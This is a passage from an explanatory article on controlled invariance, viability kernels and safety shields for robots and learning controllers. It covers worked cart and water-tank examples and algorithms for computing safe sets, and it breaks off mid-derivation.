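# Controlled invariance and recursive feasibility: how to guarantee that a robot always has a safe action

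## Why obeying the limits now does not ensure a safe action later

Controlled invariance is a concept from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes over time. A set of situations is controlled invariant when, from each situation in it, the machine has at least one action that leads to another situation in the set. A robot that starts inside such a set and takes only those actions will always have an acceptable action available, however long it operates. Recursive feasibility is a related property of controllers that make a new plan at every step. If such a controller can find an admissible plan now, it will be able to find one at every later step. Engineers use both ideas to provide a safety guarantee for a controller whose behaviour they cannot analyse directly, such as a neural network or a large hand-written program. The guarantee has to cover future steps because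 a robot can obey every safety limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later.

### The cart and the wall

A cart is moving at 3 m/s along a straight track towards a wall 4 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s every second. The only safety rule is that the cart must not hit the wall. The cart obeys that rule now, but it cannot avoid a crash. Even with the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall after two seconds, still moving at 1 m/s, and with gentler braking it would hit the wall faster.

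The states that can be saved are exactly those in which the distance d to the wall is at least v²/2. Under full braking the speed falls evenly from v to zero in v seconds, so the average speed is v/2 and the cart travels v²/2 metres before it stops. If d is smaller than that, the cart hits the wall whatever the controller does, because the speed after t seconds is at least v − t and the cart would need at least v²/2 metres for the first v seconds. From 3 m/s the cart needs 4.5 m to stop, and from 6 m/s it needs 18 m.

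LaValle works through the same case in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his planning textbook, using a particle of unit mass and a force between −1 and 1. He also points out that if a robot has no momentum, so that the controller can set its velocity at will, the only states that lead inevitably to a collision are those already in collision. For a robot with momentum, the distance needed to stop grows with speed, and for the cart it grows with the square of the speed.

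A few terms make it possible to say this for robots in general. The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that one needs in order to predict what can happen next. For the cart it is the pair (d, v). The distance alone would not do, since 4 m is ample at 1 m/s and hopeless at 3 m/s, and if a second cart were coming the other way, its position and speed would belong to the state as well. The action is what the controller chooses, here an acceleration a, and the actuator limits confine it to the range from −1 to 1 m/s². The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. A digital controller typically picks an acceleration and holds it for a short period of h seconds, after which

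d⁺ = d − vh − ah²/2 and v⁺ = v + ah.

A disturbance is any influence the robot does not choose, such as a push, a slope in the track, an error in the model, or another agent's move. The theory assumes that disturbances stay within a stated bound. The constraint set contains the states in which the robot breaks no safety limit at that moment. For the cart, these are all states with d ≥ 0, if standing still against the wall is allowed.

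*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on supervising unverified controllers, bases its definition of safety on the difference between obeying the limits now and being able to keep obeying them. In one example, two aircraft must stay at least 30 m apart. A wingman slightly more than 30 m from the leader, but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, is still inside the constraint set but is certain to leave it. A state is called non-viable if it obeys the constraints now but no course of action can obey them forever.

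### The definition, and why it lasts

Write x for the state, u for the action, w for the disturbance and f for the dynamics, so that the next state is x⁺ = f(x, u, w). Let U be the set of actions that the actuators allow, W the set of disturbances within the bound, and K the constraint set. A subset C of K is a controlled invariant set if

for every x in C there is a u in U such that f(x, u, w) lies in C for every w in W.

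When there are disturbances, the set is usually called a robust controlled invariant set. An action u that passes this test at x is a safe action at x.

For the cart without disturbances, let C contain every state with d ≥ 0 in which the cart is standing, moving away from the wall, or moving towards it with d ≥ v²/2. A cart that is standing or moving away can hold its speed, and its distance will not shrink. For a cart on its way to the wall, full braking is a safe action. Putting a = −1 into the two equations above gives

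d⁺ − (v⁺)²/2 = d − v²/2,

so the spare distance at the end of the period is the same as at the start, whatever the length of the period. If the period is long enough for the cart to stop and begin rolling back, it ends up moving away from the wall with d⁺ ≥ 0, and at its closest point it was d − v²/2 from the wall. So C is controlled invariant.

The definition covers only one step, but induction extends the guarantee to all later steps. If the state at step k is in C, then by definition the robot has a safe action. Taking that action keeps the state at step k + 1 in C, whichever allowed disturbance occurs, so the robot has a safe action there too. A robot that starts in C and takes a safe action at each step therefore always has another one available, and because C is part of K, it never breaks a limit.

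The argument holds whichever safe action the robot takes, whether a learned policy, a human operator or a random draw selects it, and the robot may choose differently each time. The range of safe actions shrinks as the state nears the edge of the set, but every state in the set has at least one. At 3 m/s and 5 m from the wall, with a control period of 0.1 s, the cart may brake, coast or even accelerate at up to about 0.65 m/s². If it coasts for one period, it will be 4.7 m from the wall and must brake at 0.33 m/s² or more in the next. If it is still moving at 3 m/s when it is 4.5 m from the wall, only full braking is safe.

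The argument holds only if the dynamics f are right up to the allowed disturbance, the disturbance stays in W, the controller has the true state, and the actuators can deliver every input in U. Errors are harmless only when the assumptions were too pessimistic. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that a robust controlled invariant set keeps its property when the robot gains actions or the range of disturbances shrinks. For example, a set computed for weak brakes still holds for strong ones. But if the set is computed for brakes of 1 m/s² and a wet floor reduces them to 0.8 m/s², the cart needs 5.6 m to stop from 3 m/s, so it hits the wall from 4.5 m away, where the calculation had classed it as safe.

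Controlled invariance differs from positive invariance (or forward invariance), in which the controller is already fixed and the state stays in the set. Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is a property of the robot together with its controller, so replacing the controller may change the set or eliminate it. Controlled invariance requires only that a suitable controller exist. Choosing one safe action for each state in C gives such a controller, and C is positively invariant under it.

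### The largest such set

The single state in which the cart stands still at 10 m is a controlled invariant set, because the action a = 0 keeps the cart there. This set is useless because the cart can never move. A designer wants the largest controlled invariant set because it interferes least with the robot's task.

K contains a largest controlled invariant set. To see why, let A and B be controlled invariant sets inside K, and take any state in their union. If the state is in A, some action keeps the next state in A, and therefore in the union, for every allowed disturbance. The same holds if the state is in B, so the union is controlled invariant. This argument works for any number of sets, including infinitely many, so the union of all controlled invariant sets inside K is also controlled invariant and contains all the others. This union is the viability kernel, and it may be empty.

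The kernel is also the set V of all states from which some strategy obeys the limits forever, whatever the disturbance does. To see why, suppose the robot starts in V and takes the first action of a strategy that works from there. If an allowed disturbance could then carry it outside V, the rest of the strategy would have to protect it from a state where no strategy can, which is a contradiction. Every possible next state therefore lies in V, so V is controlled invariant. By the induction above, V also contains every other controlled invariant set in K. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, an overview of the field, accordingly states that a controller can guarantee its constraints for all time if and only if the state lies in a (robust) controlled invariant set. Any method that guarantees safety forever thus relies on such a set, even if its designer never wrote it down. For the cart,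 the kernel is the set C from the previous pages, since every other state with d ≥ 0 ends in a crash.

Unlike their union, the intersection of two controlled invariant sets may not be controlled invariant, so certifying hazards one at a time does not ensure safety when they occur together. Suppose a cart that cannot stop is about to reach a fork. If an obstacle blocks only one branch, the cart's state is viable because it can take the other. If obstacles block both branches, the cart will hit one of them, even though its state lies in the viability kernel for each obstacle alone. The kernel for both constraints together can therefore be much smaller than the overlap of the two separate kernels. *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2019) accordingly lists collision checks that treat one obstacle at a time among the methods that improve a robot's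 chances of staying safe without strictly guaranteeing it.

Being able to stay within the limits for any finite number of steps does not guarantee that a robot can do so forever. Suppose the cart that cannot stop must choose among infinitely many dead-end tracks, one of every length. For any number of steps, some track is long enough, but every track ends. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) gives examples of this kind and a condition that rules them out. If the sets of still-admissible pairs of state and action are compact (in ordinary coordinates, closed and bounded), the states from which the robot can stay within its limits for any finite number of steps are exactly those from which it can do so forever. The condition always holds when there are finitely many states and actions. For continuous motion, it holds under mild assumptions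 that still need to be checked.

### Who chooses first

Disturbances shrink the kernel. Suppose a push can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case, the cart then brakes at only 0.8 m/s², so it needs v²/1.6 metres to stop, or 5.6 m from a speed of 3 m/s. If the push could exceed 1 m/s², the kernel would be empty, because a push stronger than the brakes can drive the cart into the wall from anywhere.

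Under disturbance, a robot outside the kernel has no guarantee of staying safe, but it will not necessarily fail. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Input Delays* (2020) describes the states outside as those from which disturbances can force a violation, and those disturbances may well not occur. For example, a cart at 5 m and 3 m/s stops comfortably if nobody pushes it.

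The definition requires the controller to choose its action before it knows the disturbance, so one action has to work against every w in W. The requirement is weaker if the controller knows the current w before it acts, because it can then choose a different action for each w. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) defines the two cases separately and calls the disturbance measurable in the second case.

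Whether a robot senses a disturbance before or after it chooses its move can determine whether it has any safe states at all. Suppose a robot stands on a strip 2 m wide. In each step something shoves it 1.5 m to the left or right, and it can move itself by up to 1.5 m in the same step. If it senses the shove before it moves, it can cancel it, and the whole strip is controlled invariant. If it must choose its move first, the two places where it may end up are 3 m apart. They cannot both lie on the strip, so the kernel is empty. If a designer assumes that the robot can react to a disturbance that it actually learns of one step late, the resulting proof does not apply to that robot. For the cart, the order makes no difference, because full braking is the best reply to every push.

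Safety is harder still to guarantee if the robot commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. On the same strip, with shoves of at most 0.4 m per step, a robot that observes its position after each step can always aim for the middle and will never end up more than 0.4 m from it. If it has to fix all its moves in advance, the shoves can add up, and three in the same direction may leave it 1.2 m from its planned position, which is off the strip even if it planned to be in the middle. Guarantees under disturbance therefore normally apply to feedback rules, which assign an action to each observed state, rather than to fixed plans.

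In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971), Bertsekas and Rhodes described this order as a game between Controller and Nature. Nature picks the initial state, Controller picks an action, Nature picks a disturbance, and the two continue to alternate, each knowing all the earlier moves. They acknowledged that treating Nature as an active adversary is pessimistic. The result requires only a bound on the disturbances, not their probabilities. It also ignores how rare the worst case is, and a generous bound can take away most of the robot's room for manoeuvre.

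### One idea under several names

Researchers in several fields arrived at this set independently and gave it different names. In game solving, where computer scientists study two-player games on finite graphs, the kernel is the winning region of the player who must stay within the allowed states.

| Notion | Viability theory | Control theory | Game solving | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | viability constraints | state constraints | allowed states | states free of collision |
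| Controlled invariant set | viability domain | controlled (or control) invariant set | set that the player can hold | safe set |
| Viability kernel | viability kernel; discriminating kernel under disturbance | maximal (robust) controlled invariant set | winning region | all states outside the region of inevitable collision |
| Non-viable state | nonviable state | allowed state outside the maximal set | losing state | inevitable collision state |

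*Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems* (Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues, 2013) explains how the first two vocabularies correspond. It also describes the invariance kernel, the set of states from which every trajectory stays within the constraints whatever the inputs are, so no control is needed.

Two of the terms in the table have more than one meaning in the literature. Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for the controlled invariant set, but *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets* uses it for the constraint set. Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, used "viability domain" for the region that the constraints mark out, whereas later authors reserve it for a set that the system can stay in. Before relying on a claim that a robot "stays in the safe set", a reader needs to know which of the two sets the author means.

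The mathematics is more than fifty years old. Bertsekas and Rhodes studied how to keep a trajectory inside a "tube" of states for a finite number of steps, and were thinking of chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry. A year later Bertsekas extended the problem to infinitely many steps. He called a set "strongly reachable" if a controller can keep the state in the set from every starting point in it, which is the same property as robust controlled invariance. He proved that a set has this property exactly when the one-step test removes no state from it, and that a largest such subset exists whenever the limits can be kept from at least one starting state. He also showed that if any controller can keep the limits, so can one whose rule never changes with time, so the robot needs no memory beyond the current state. This last result assumes perfect measurements of the state. Bertsekas and Rhodes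 had found only sufficient conditions for noisy measurements.

Aubin wanted a mathematics for economies and evolving species, where nobody can predict the future or write down a single equation of motion, but where one can still ask which courses keep the system alive. He assigned a set of permitted controls to each state and observed that the larger these sets are, the more robust the regulation is. Roboticists now call this assignment the regulation map, and it lists the safe actions at each state. Aubin also described a policy of inertia, which keeps the current control while the state is inside the domain and looks for another only at the boundary. If the domain is the constraint set, the cart crashes under this policy because the boundary is the wall. The policy works if the domain is the kernel and the controller can respond at the instant d reaches v²/2. Mitchell and colleagues object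 that no real controller can do this, since it reads the state only at intervals and holds its action in between, so it has to switch a little earlier. In 1982 Aubin thought it was too early to apply the theory in engineering.

By the end of the century, control engineers had a sizeable literature of their own. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed it with 178 references. The literature has kept growing. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) lists extensions to polynomial systems, systems that switch between modes and systems with time delays, and treats computing the largest set as a research problem in its own right.

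Robotics researchers rediscovered the kernel by defining the states outside it. In the early 2000s Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?*, defined an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows, and concluded that a robot should never enter one. LaValle gives the example of a small aircraft flying into a cave. If no manoeuvre inside the cave avoids a crash, every state in the cave is an inevitable collision state, and so is every state outside from which the aircraft can no longer avoid flying in. A car stuck in a dead-end alley still counts as safe, because it can stop and stay there forever.

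Bouguerra and colleagues point out that when collision is the only constraint, the inevitable collision states are the non-viable states. They prefer the viability formulation because robots have other limits to respect. For example, a walking machine must keep its balance, and an aircraft must fly fast enough not to stall. They also note that some roboticists settled for "passive safety" because the exact set was too hard to obtain. Passive safety guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. A stronger version also requires that the other party had the chance to avoid the collision. For a cart in front of a wall, passive safety is as good as the full guarantee because the wall does not move. It is a much weaker guarantee among moving people and vehicles, because a robot that has stopped in the path of a lorry still satisfies it.

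## Computing the set when the states are finite

When a robot's model has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the viability kernel exactly. Computer scientists treat the problem as a safety game against the environment, in which the robot loses if it leaves the allowed states and the kernel is its winning region. The computer starts with all the allowed states and repeatedly deletes any from which no action is guaranteed to keep the robot in the states that remain.

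### Deleting the losing states

For a set X of states, the predecessor set Pre(X) contains every state from which some action surely leads into X in one step. "Surely" means whatever the environment does. If F is the set of allowed states, the algorithm computes

W₀ = F, then Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ Pre(Wᵢ) for i = 0, 1, 2, …

and stops when Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ. Each round deletes every state from which no action surely stays among the states that remain.

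The algorithm must stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one state and there are only finitely many states. Each remaining state then has an action that is guaranteed to keep the robot among the remaining states, so these states form a controlled invariant set. It is the largest such set in F. If C is any controlled invariant set inside F, each state in C has an action that is guaranteed to keep the robot in C, so no round can be the first to delete a state of C.

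The computation removes a state in round k exactly when the environment can force a violation within k steps but no fewer. Giannetti (2024), in *Games on Graphs*, calls k the rank of the state and uses it to show that every state is winning either for the robot, which can stay in the allowed states forever, or for the environment, which can drive the robot out within a bounded number of steps. Neither needs memory beyond the current state to win.

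A program that rechecks every state in every round can be slow. Suppose a robot that can neither stop nor turn is in a long corridor that ends in a pit. Each round deletes only one position, so the number of checks grows with the square of the corridor's length. A faster program counts the actions that are still good in each state. When it deletes a state, it looks up all the transitions that lead there and crosses out the actions they belong to. If this brings another state's count to zero, the program deletes that state too. It examines each transition at most once, when it deletes the state the transition leads to, so the total time is linear in the number of transitions, plus the time to set up the states. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) adds that only transitions into deleted states cause this work, so the deletion is fast if few states are losing.

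In the winning region W, the safe actions are those guaranteed to keep the system in W. A designer can pick one for each state, as *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) does, or keep the whole list and use it in a shield, a component that restricts another controller to safe actions. The list contains every action that any safe controller could use in that state, because an action that may lead outside W may lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) accordingly proves that every classical safety game with a winning strategy has a least restrictive correct shield.

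### The cart on a grid

The cart example becomes a game small enough to solve by hand if the distance d to the wall is a whole number of metres from 0 to 10 and the speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 m/s, which gives 44 states. In each one-second step, the cart can change its speed by at most 1 m/s, and the distance falls by the larger of the old and new speeds. This overstates how far the cart travels, so the errors are on the safe side. The allowed states are those with d ≥ 0.

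| Round | Distances deleted at speed 1 | at speed 2 | at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | none | none | 5 |
| 4 | none | none | none |

In round 1, the algorithm deletes every state from which the cart would go past the wall even if it braked. At 2 m/s, for example, the cart covers 2 m in the next step, so distances 0 and 1 m are deleted. In round 2, the algorithm also deletes distance 2 m at that speed, because braking leads to distance 0 at 1 m/s, which was deleted in round 1. Nothing changes after round 3. The winning region then contains every state with speed 0, and the states at speeds 1, 2 and 3 m/s whose distances are at least 1, 3 and 6 m, respectively.

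The state with distance 5 and speed 3 is not deleted until round 3. If the cart brakes as hard as it can from there, it will be at distance 2 with speed 2 after one step and at distance 0 with speed 1 after two. Both states are allowed, but the third step takes it past the wall. A controller that simulates one or two steps ahead will therefore accept this state, and a check of three steps would miss a similar state at a higher speed. The deletion algorithm continues until it has found every losing state, so it is not limited to a fixed number of steps.

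The permitted actions follow from the three stopping distances. The table gives the smallest distance at which each action is safe.

| Speed now | Slow down by 1 | Keep speed | Speed up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | – |

This table is a complete shield for the gridded cart. At 3 m/s, the cart must brake at distances 6 to 8, and from distance 9 it may also keep its speed.

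Now suppose the environment can make the brakes fail for one step, once. The state must include whether the failure has already happened, which doubles the number of states. Before the failure, the cart must have room for one extra step at its current speed, so the smallest safe distances at speeds 1, 2 and 3 rise to 2, 5 and 9. If the brakes could fail at every step, a moving cart could never be guaranteed to stop, and only the states with speed 0 would remain in the safe set.

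### A water tank whose valve must not switch too often

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to a hot-water tank. A learning program opens and closes the inflow valve to save heating energy, but is not told in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after every switch.

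In the model, the level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. Once the controller opens the valve, it cannot close it for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out. It may therefore open the valve only at 93 litres or less, since 93 + 6 = 99. Once it closes the valve, up to 3 litres can flow out before it can open the valve again, so it may close the valve only at 4 litres or more, since 4 − 3 = 1. Solving the game gives the same two thresholds. No further margin is necessary, because closing the valve at 99 litres stops the level from rising. Opening it at 1 litre stops the level from falling, because the inflow is then at least as large as the outflow.

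As with the cart, a check over a short horizon would fail here. If the controller opens the valve at 95 litres, the level can reach at most 99 after two seconds but may exceed the limit in the third. By then the controller cannot prevent this, because it has had to keep the valve open.

The game has 602 states, and most of them are winning. They include an error state, which represents all violations of the rules, and what the paper calls a paradise state, which represents all tank behaviour that the model excludes. The robot's side wins automatically in the paradise state, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. For example, if the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the tank may overflow and the outcome still counts as a win in the game. The program computed the shield in less than a second.

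Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield never leaves the controller without an action, by the same induction as for any controlled invariant set. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state this requirement in general form and call it realizability. After any sequence of permitted choices, the controller must be able to continue with permitted choices, whatever the environment does. A filter that forbids only actions that immediately break a limit fails this requirement. On the gridded cart, it would permit braking from distance 5 at speed 3 and again from distance 2 at speed 2, but at distance 0 and speed 1 it would have to forbid every action. In continuous spaces, realizability must be checked separately.

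The other property is minimal interference. The shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The real environment may be milder. In one state of the tank game, for example, the shield forbids closing the valve even though the level might stay where it is. A coarser model allows more possible environments, so the shield forbids more actions.

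### Rules about the past

The three-second rule is about the order of events, and the water level alone does not show whether the controller has obeyed it. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a language that adds words for time to ordinary logic. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", half of the valve rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that. The formula is in the safety part of the language, where any violation of a rule can be detected after finitely many steps. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" is not a safety rule, because no finite delay proves that the robot will never arrive.

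A program can translate any safety rule into an automaton, a finite machine that reads what happens step by step and stores only what it needs to detect a violation. For the valve, it stores the current position and whether the last switch was one, two, or at least three seconds ago. Each state of the game then pairs a state of the environment model with a state of the automaton. In this product, the rule about the past becomes a limit on the current state, so the deletion algorithm works unchanged. The shield must also run the automaton during operation, because the safe actions now depend on the automaton's state.

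Many useful rules need little memory. A limit such as "the level never falls below 1 litre" needs none, apart from an error state. Alshiekh and colleagues forbade a robot in a 9 × 9 grid world from staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and the shield took 2 seconds to compute.

In the worst case, however, the automaton is enormous. Suppose a robot may enter an n-bit code at a door only if somebody has transmitted that code before. The automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible codes have been transmitted, which takes 2^(2ⁿ) memory states. That is 256 states for 3-bit codes and more than four billion for 5-bit codes. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) shows that the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and that the number of transitions grows exponentially with the number of input and output variables. With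 this many transitions, even an algorithm that runs in time linear in their number is impractical.

One remedy is to describe the automaton by logical formulas over a set of variables instead of listing its states. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) uses a translation by Kupferman and Vardi to obtain a description that is only exponentially long. This often saves memory, but solving the game still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and no method can avoid that. Restricting the rules to those whose obedience and violation both show after finitely many steps does not help either, because the example behind the lower bound is such a rule, according to *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017). A designer should therefore check the size of the automaton for the actual rule, since the length of the formula is a poor guide to it.

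### Grids over continuous states

Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so to use the algorithm, engineers divide the state space into cells and play the game on the cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction. An action leads from cell C to cell C′ if it can take at least one state in C to a state in C′. The robot picks the action, the opponent picks any cell that the action can reach, and the robot loses if that cell is not entirely within the limits. If the robot can win from a cell, the same actions are safe from every real state in it.

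The converse does not hold, because in each step the opponent can choose the worst point in the cell, even if the robot's last movement could not have ended there. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of a point that circles a round obstacle forever. Every path that starts outside the obstacle is safe. On a grid with cells of width 1, however, each cell contains some point whose path leads into a cell already marked unsafe, and the algorithm deletes the whole grid after a few rounds. An empty result from a coarse grid is therefore no evidence that the robot has no safe states.

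Finer cells reduce this loss but increase the number of states. If the control period is h seconds and speeds come in steps of h m/s, the gridded cart needs v(v + h)/2 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. From 3 m/s that is 6 m for h = 1 and 4.65 m for h = 0.1, while the real cart needs 4.5 m. The state at 5 m, which is deleted in the coarse game, is therefore safe in the finer one. On the same 10 m track, the number of states rises from 44 to 31,031.

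The number of cells grows much faster when there are more variables. A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells for the cart's two variables. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, and the same resolution would require 10²⁴ cells. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 4 for the cart and by 4,096 for the arm.

Designers therefore leave out every variable that the safety rule does not need. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a program to play a submarine game from raw screen images, but built its shield from the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board. They could read these values from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to measure them. Brorholt and colleagues built a shield for a pole balanced on a moving cart. The rule concerned only the pole, so they computed the shield from its angle and angular speed and left out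 the cart's position and speed.

They also found that changing coordinates can make a coarse grid sufficient. For the circling point, they used the angle and the distance from the centre. The distance stays constant along a path, so the edges of the cells run parallel to the motion, and the algorithm deletes only the cells that touch the obstacle. For the cart and the wall, the corresponding coordinate is the spare distance s = d − v²/2, which stays constant under full braking. In the coordinates (s, v), the edge of the kernel for an approaching cart is the straight line s = 0, which even wide cells can follow.

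Brorholt and colleagues tried three systems.

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | angle and a corrected angular speed | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

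The ball example shows how much depends on the choice of coordinates. The ball's mechanical energy is constant in free flight, so energy is a good coordinate, and together with velocity it determines the full state. When energy was paired with height instead, the coordinates did not distinguish a rising ball from a falling one, and the algorithm marked every cell unsafe. For the pole, the researchers knew of no suitable constant quantity. They ran only three rounds of deletion on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the boundary that appeared, and measured the angular speed relative to that curve. This heuristic worked, but they do not claim that it will work elsewhere.

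The comparison is also limited because the researchers chose the grid sizes by eye to make the shields before and after the transformation look alike, and neither shield permits strictly more than the other. Their program also finds the transitions between cells by sampling. In earlier work on the ball, sampling took 19 minutes, while a method that bounds every possible movement took 41 hours. But sampling can miss a transition, so the guarantee is weaker than the one in the theory.

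The finished shield, stored as a table, may still be too large for a small on-board computer. Brorholt and colleagues converted theirs into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of comparisons. This reduced the original ball shield from 520,000 cells to 940 nodes, and the transformed one from 650 cells to 49 nodes.

### When a small risk is acceptable

A safety game requires an action to be safe under every possible outcome, however unlikely. If every action carries even a tiny chance of a collision, the winning region is empty and the shield has no action it can allow. Many designers therefore use a Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each outcome of an action, and require only that the total probability of a violation stay below a threshold.

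The simplest approach limits the risk of each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that does this for standard learning software. For each action in each state, the library computes the risk, which is the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield permits the action if its risk does not exceed a threshold that the user sets. If no action in a state qualifies, the shield permits the least risky ones, so the robot always has a permitted action, but in those states the risk exceeds the threshold.

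Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run, because the shield does not require the robot to act as safely as it can afterwards. If a robot takes ten actions in a row, each with a 5 per cent risk of a violation but otherwise harmless, the shield permits all ten, but the probability of a violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to a related kind of shield, which compares each action's risk with the lowest risk achievable in that state.

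Heck and colleagues then asked whether a better shield could make every controller safe over the whole run while leaving unchanged every controller that is already safe. The classical shield does both when the threshold is zero. For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, however, they proved that there is a model with only five states in which no shield can do both.

Their example uses a threshold of one half. A coin toss sends the robot to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a risky action, and the risky action always ends in a violation. A controller that takes the risk only in the left room, or only in the right room, fails with probability one half, which is acceptable. A shield that never interferes with either of these controllers must permit the risky action in both rooms. But then it also permits a controller that takes the risk in both rooms and always fails.

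The shield cannot distinguish these controllers because it observes only the room that the robot has entered. Risks add up across the branches, so the total probability also depends on what the controller would have done in the other room. This problem does not arise in an ordinary safety game, where permissions that are safe separately are also safe together because the union of controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant.

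A designer therefore has to either permit some unsafe controllers or restrict some safe ones. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible in all the branches that did not occur. It never restricts a safe controller, but it permits some unsafe ones. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches. It guarantees the threshold, but in their experiments it permitted no more than the classical shield. Between the two are saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted any other controller. In the example, a saturated shield may permit the risky action with probability up to p in the left room and up to 1 − p in the right. Every value of p from 0 to 1 gives a different shield, and none permits everything that another does, so the designer has to choose how to divide the permitted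 risk between the rooms.

Heck and colleagues decide this from experience. Their method starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through recorded choices one at a time and adds each one if the enlarged shield still meets the threshold. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up the risk allowance and leave too little for a later one. The shield may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit the risky action in whichever room the robot entered, and the guarantee would be lost.

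Another option is to require more information from the controller. In the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the controller chooses an action and also divides its remaining allowance of risk among the possible next states. The shield checks that the worst-case average of these allowances does not exceed the current one. Before the coin toss, a controller could assign an allowance of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages one half. The shield can then permit the risk on the left and must forbid it on the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every controller that meets this requirement is safe and that, under certain conditions on the model, such a controller can earn as much reward as any safe controller, or nearly as much. The impossibility result does not apply here because it concerns shields that receive only the history and the proposed action. An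 existing policy that outputs only actions would need an addition to output allowances too.

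## Computing the set for continuous motion with few state variables

The deletion algorithm for finite games uses the model only to compute the predecessor set of a given set, so it does not need a list of individual states. A program can therefore apply the same recursion to continuous motion if it can describe a region of continuous states with a modest amount of data and compute that region's predecessor set. But the recursion may run forever, because there are infinitely many states to delete. The description of the region also grows with the number of state variables, and for the most precise methods it becomes too large at around five or six.

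### Polyhedra and the sampled cart

Suppose the dynamics are linear, so that x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with A and B fixed, and all the limits are linear inequalities. The constraint set is then a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, which a program stores as a list of inequalities Hx ≤ h. Without the disturbance w, a state x is in the predecessor set of this polyhedron if some allowed action u gives H(Ax + Bu) ≤ h. These inequalities and the limits on u are linear in x and u, so the pairs (x, u) that satisfy them also form a polyhedron. The predecessor set is the projection of this polyhedron onto the state variables, which keeps every x that is paired with at least one u. The projection of a polyhedron is also a polyhedron, so the program can use it as the input to the next step.

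To allow for disturbances, the program first lowers each number in h by the most that an allowed disturbance can add to the left-hand side of the corresponding inequality. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, work through a two-variable example this way.

For the cart, let the position be p = −d, so that the wall is at 0 and the limit is p ≤ 0. The controller picks an acceleration u between −1 and 1 once a second and holds it, which gives

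p⁺ = p + v + u/2 and v⁺ = v + u.

The next position obeys the limit if p + v + u/2 ≤ 0, which means u ≤ −2(p + v). The actuator requires u ≥ −1. An action that satisfies both exists exactly when −1 ≤ −2(p + v), so the first step adds the inequality p + v ≤ 1/2. Projection always works like this for a single action variable. Each inequality bounds u from above or from below, and a suitable u exists if every lower bound is at most every upper bound. Ten lower and ten upper bounds can produce a hundred new inequalities, so programs have to discard the redundant ones after every step.

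Step k adds the inequality

p + kv ≤ k²/2.

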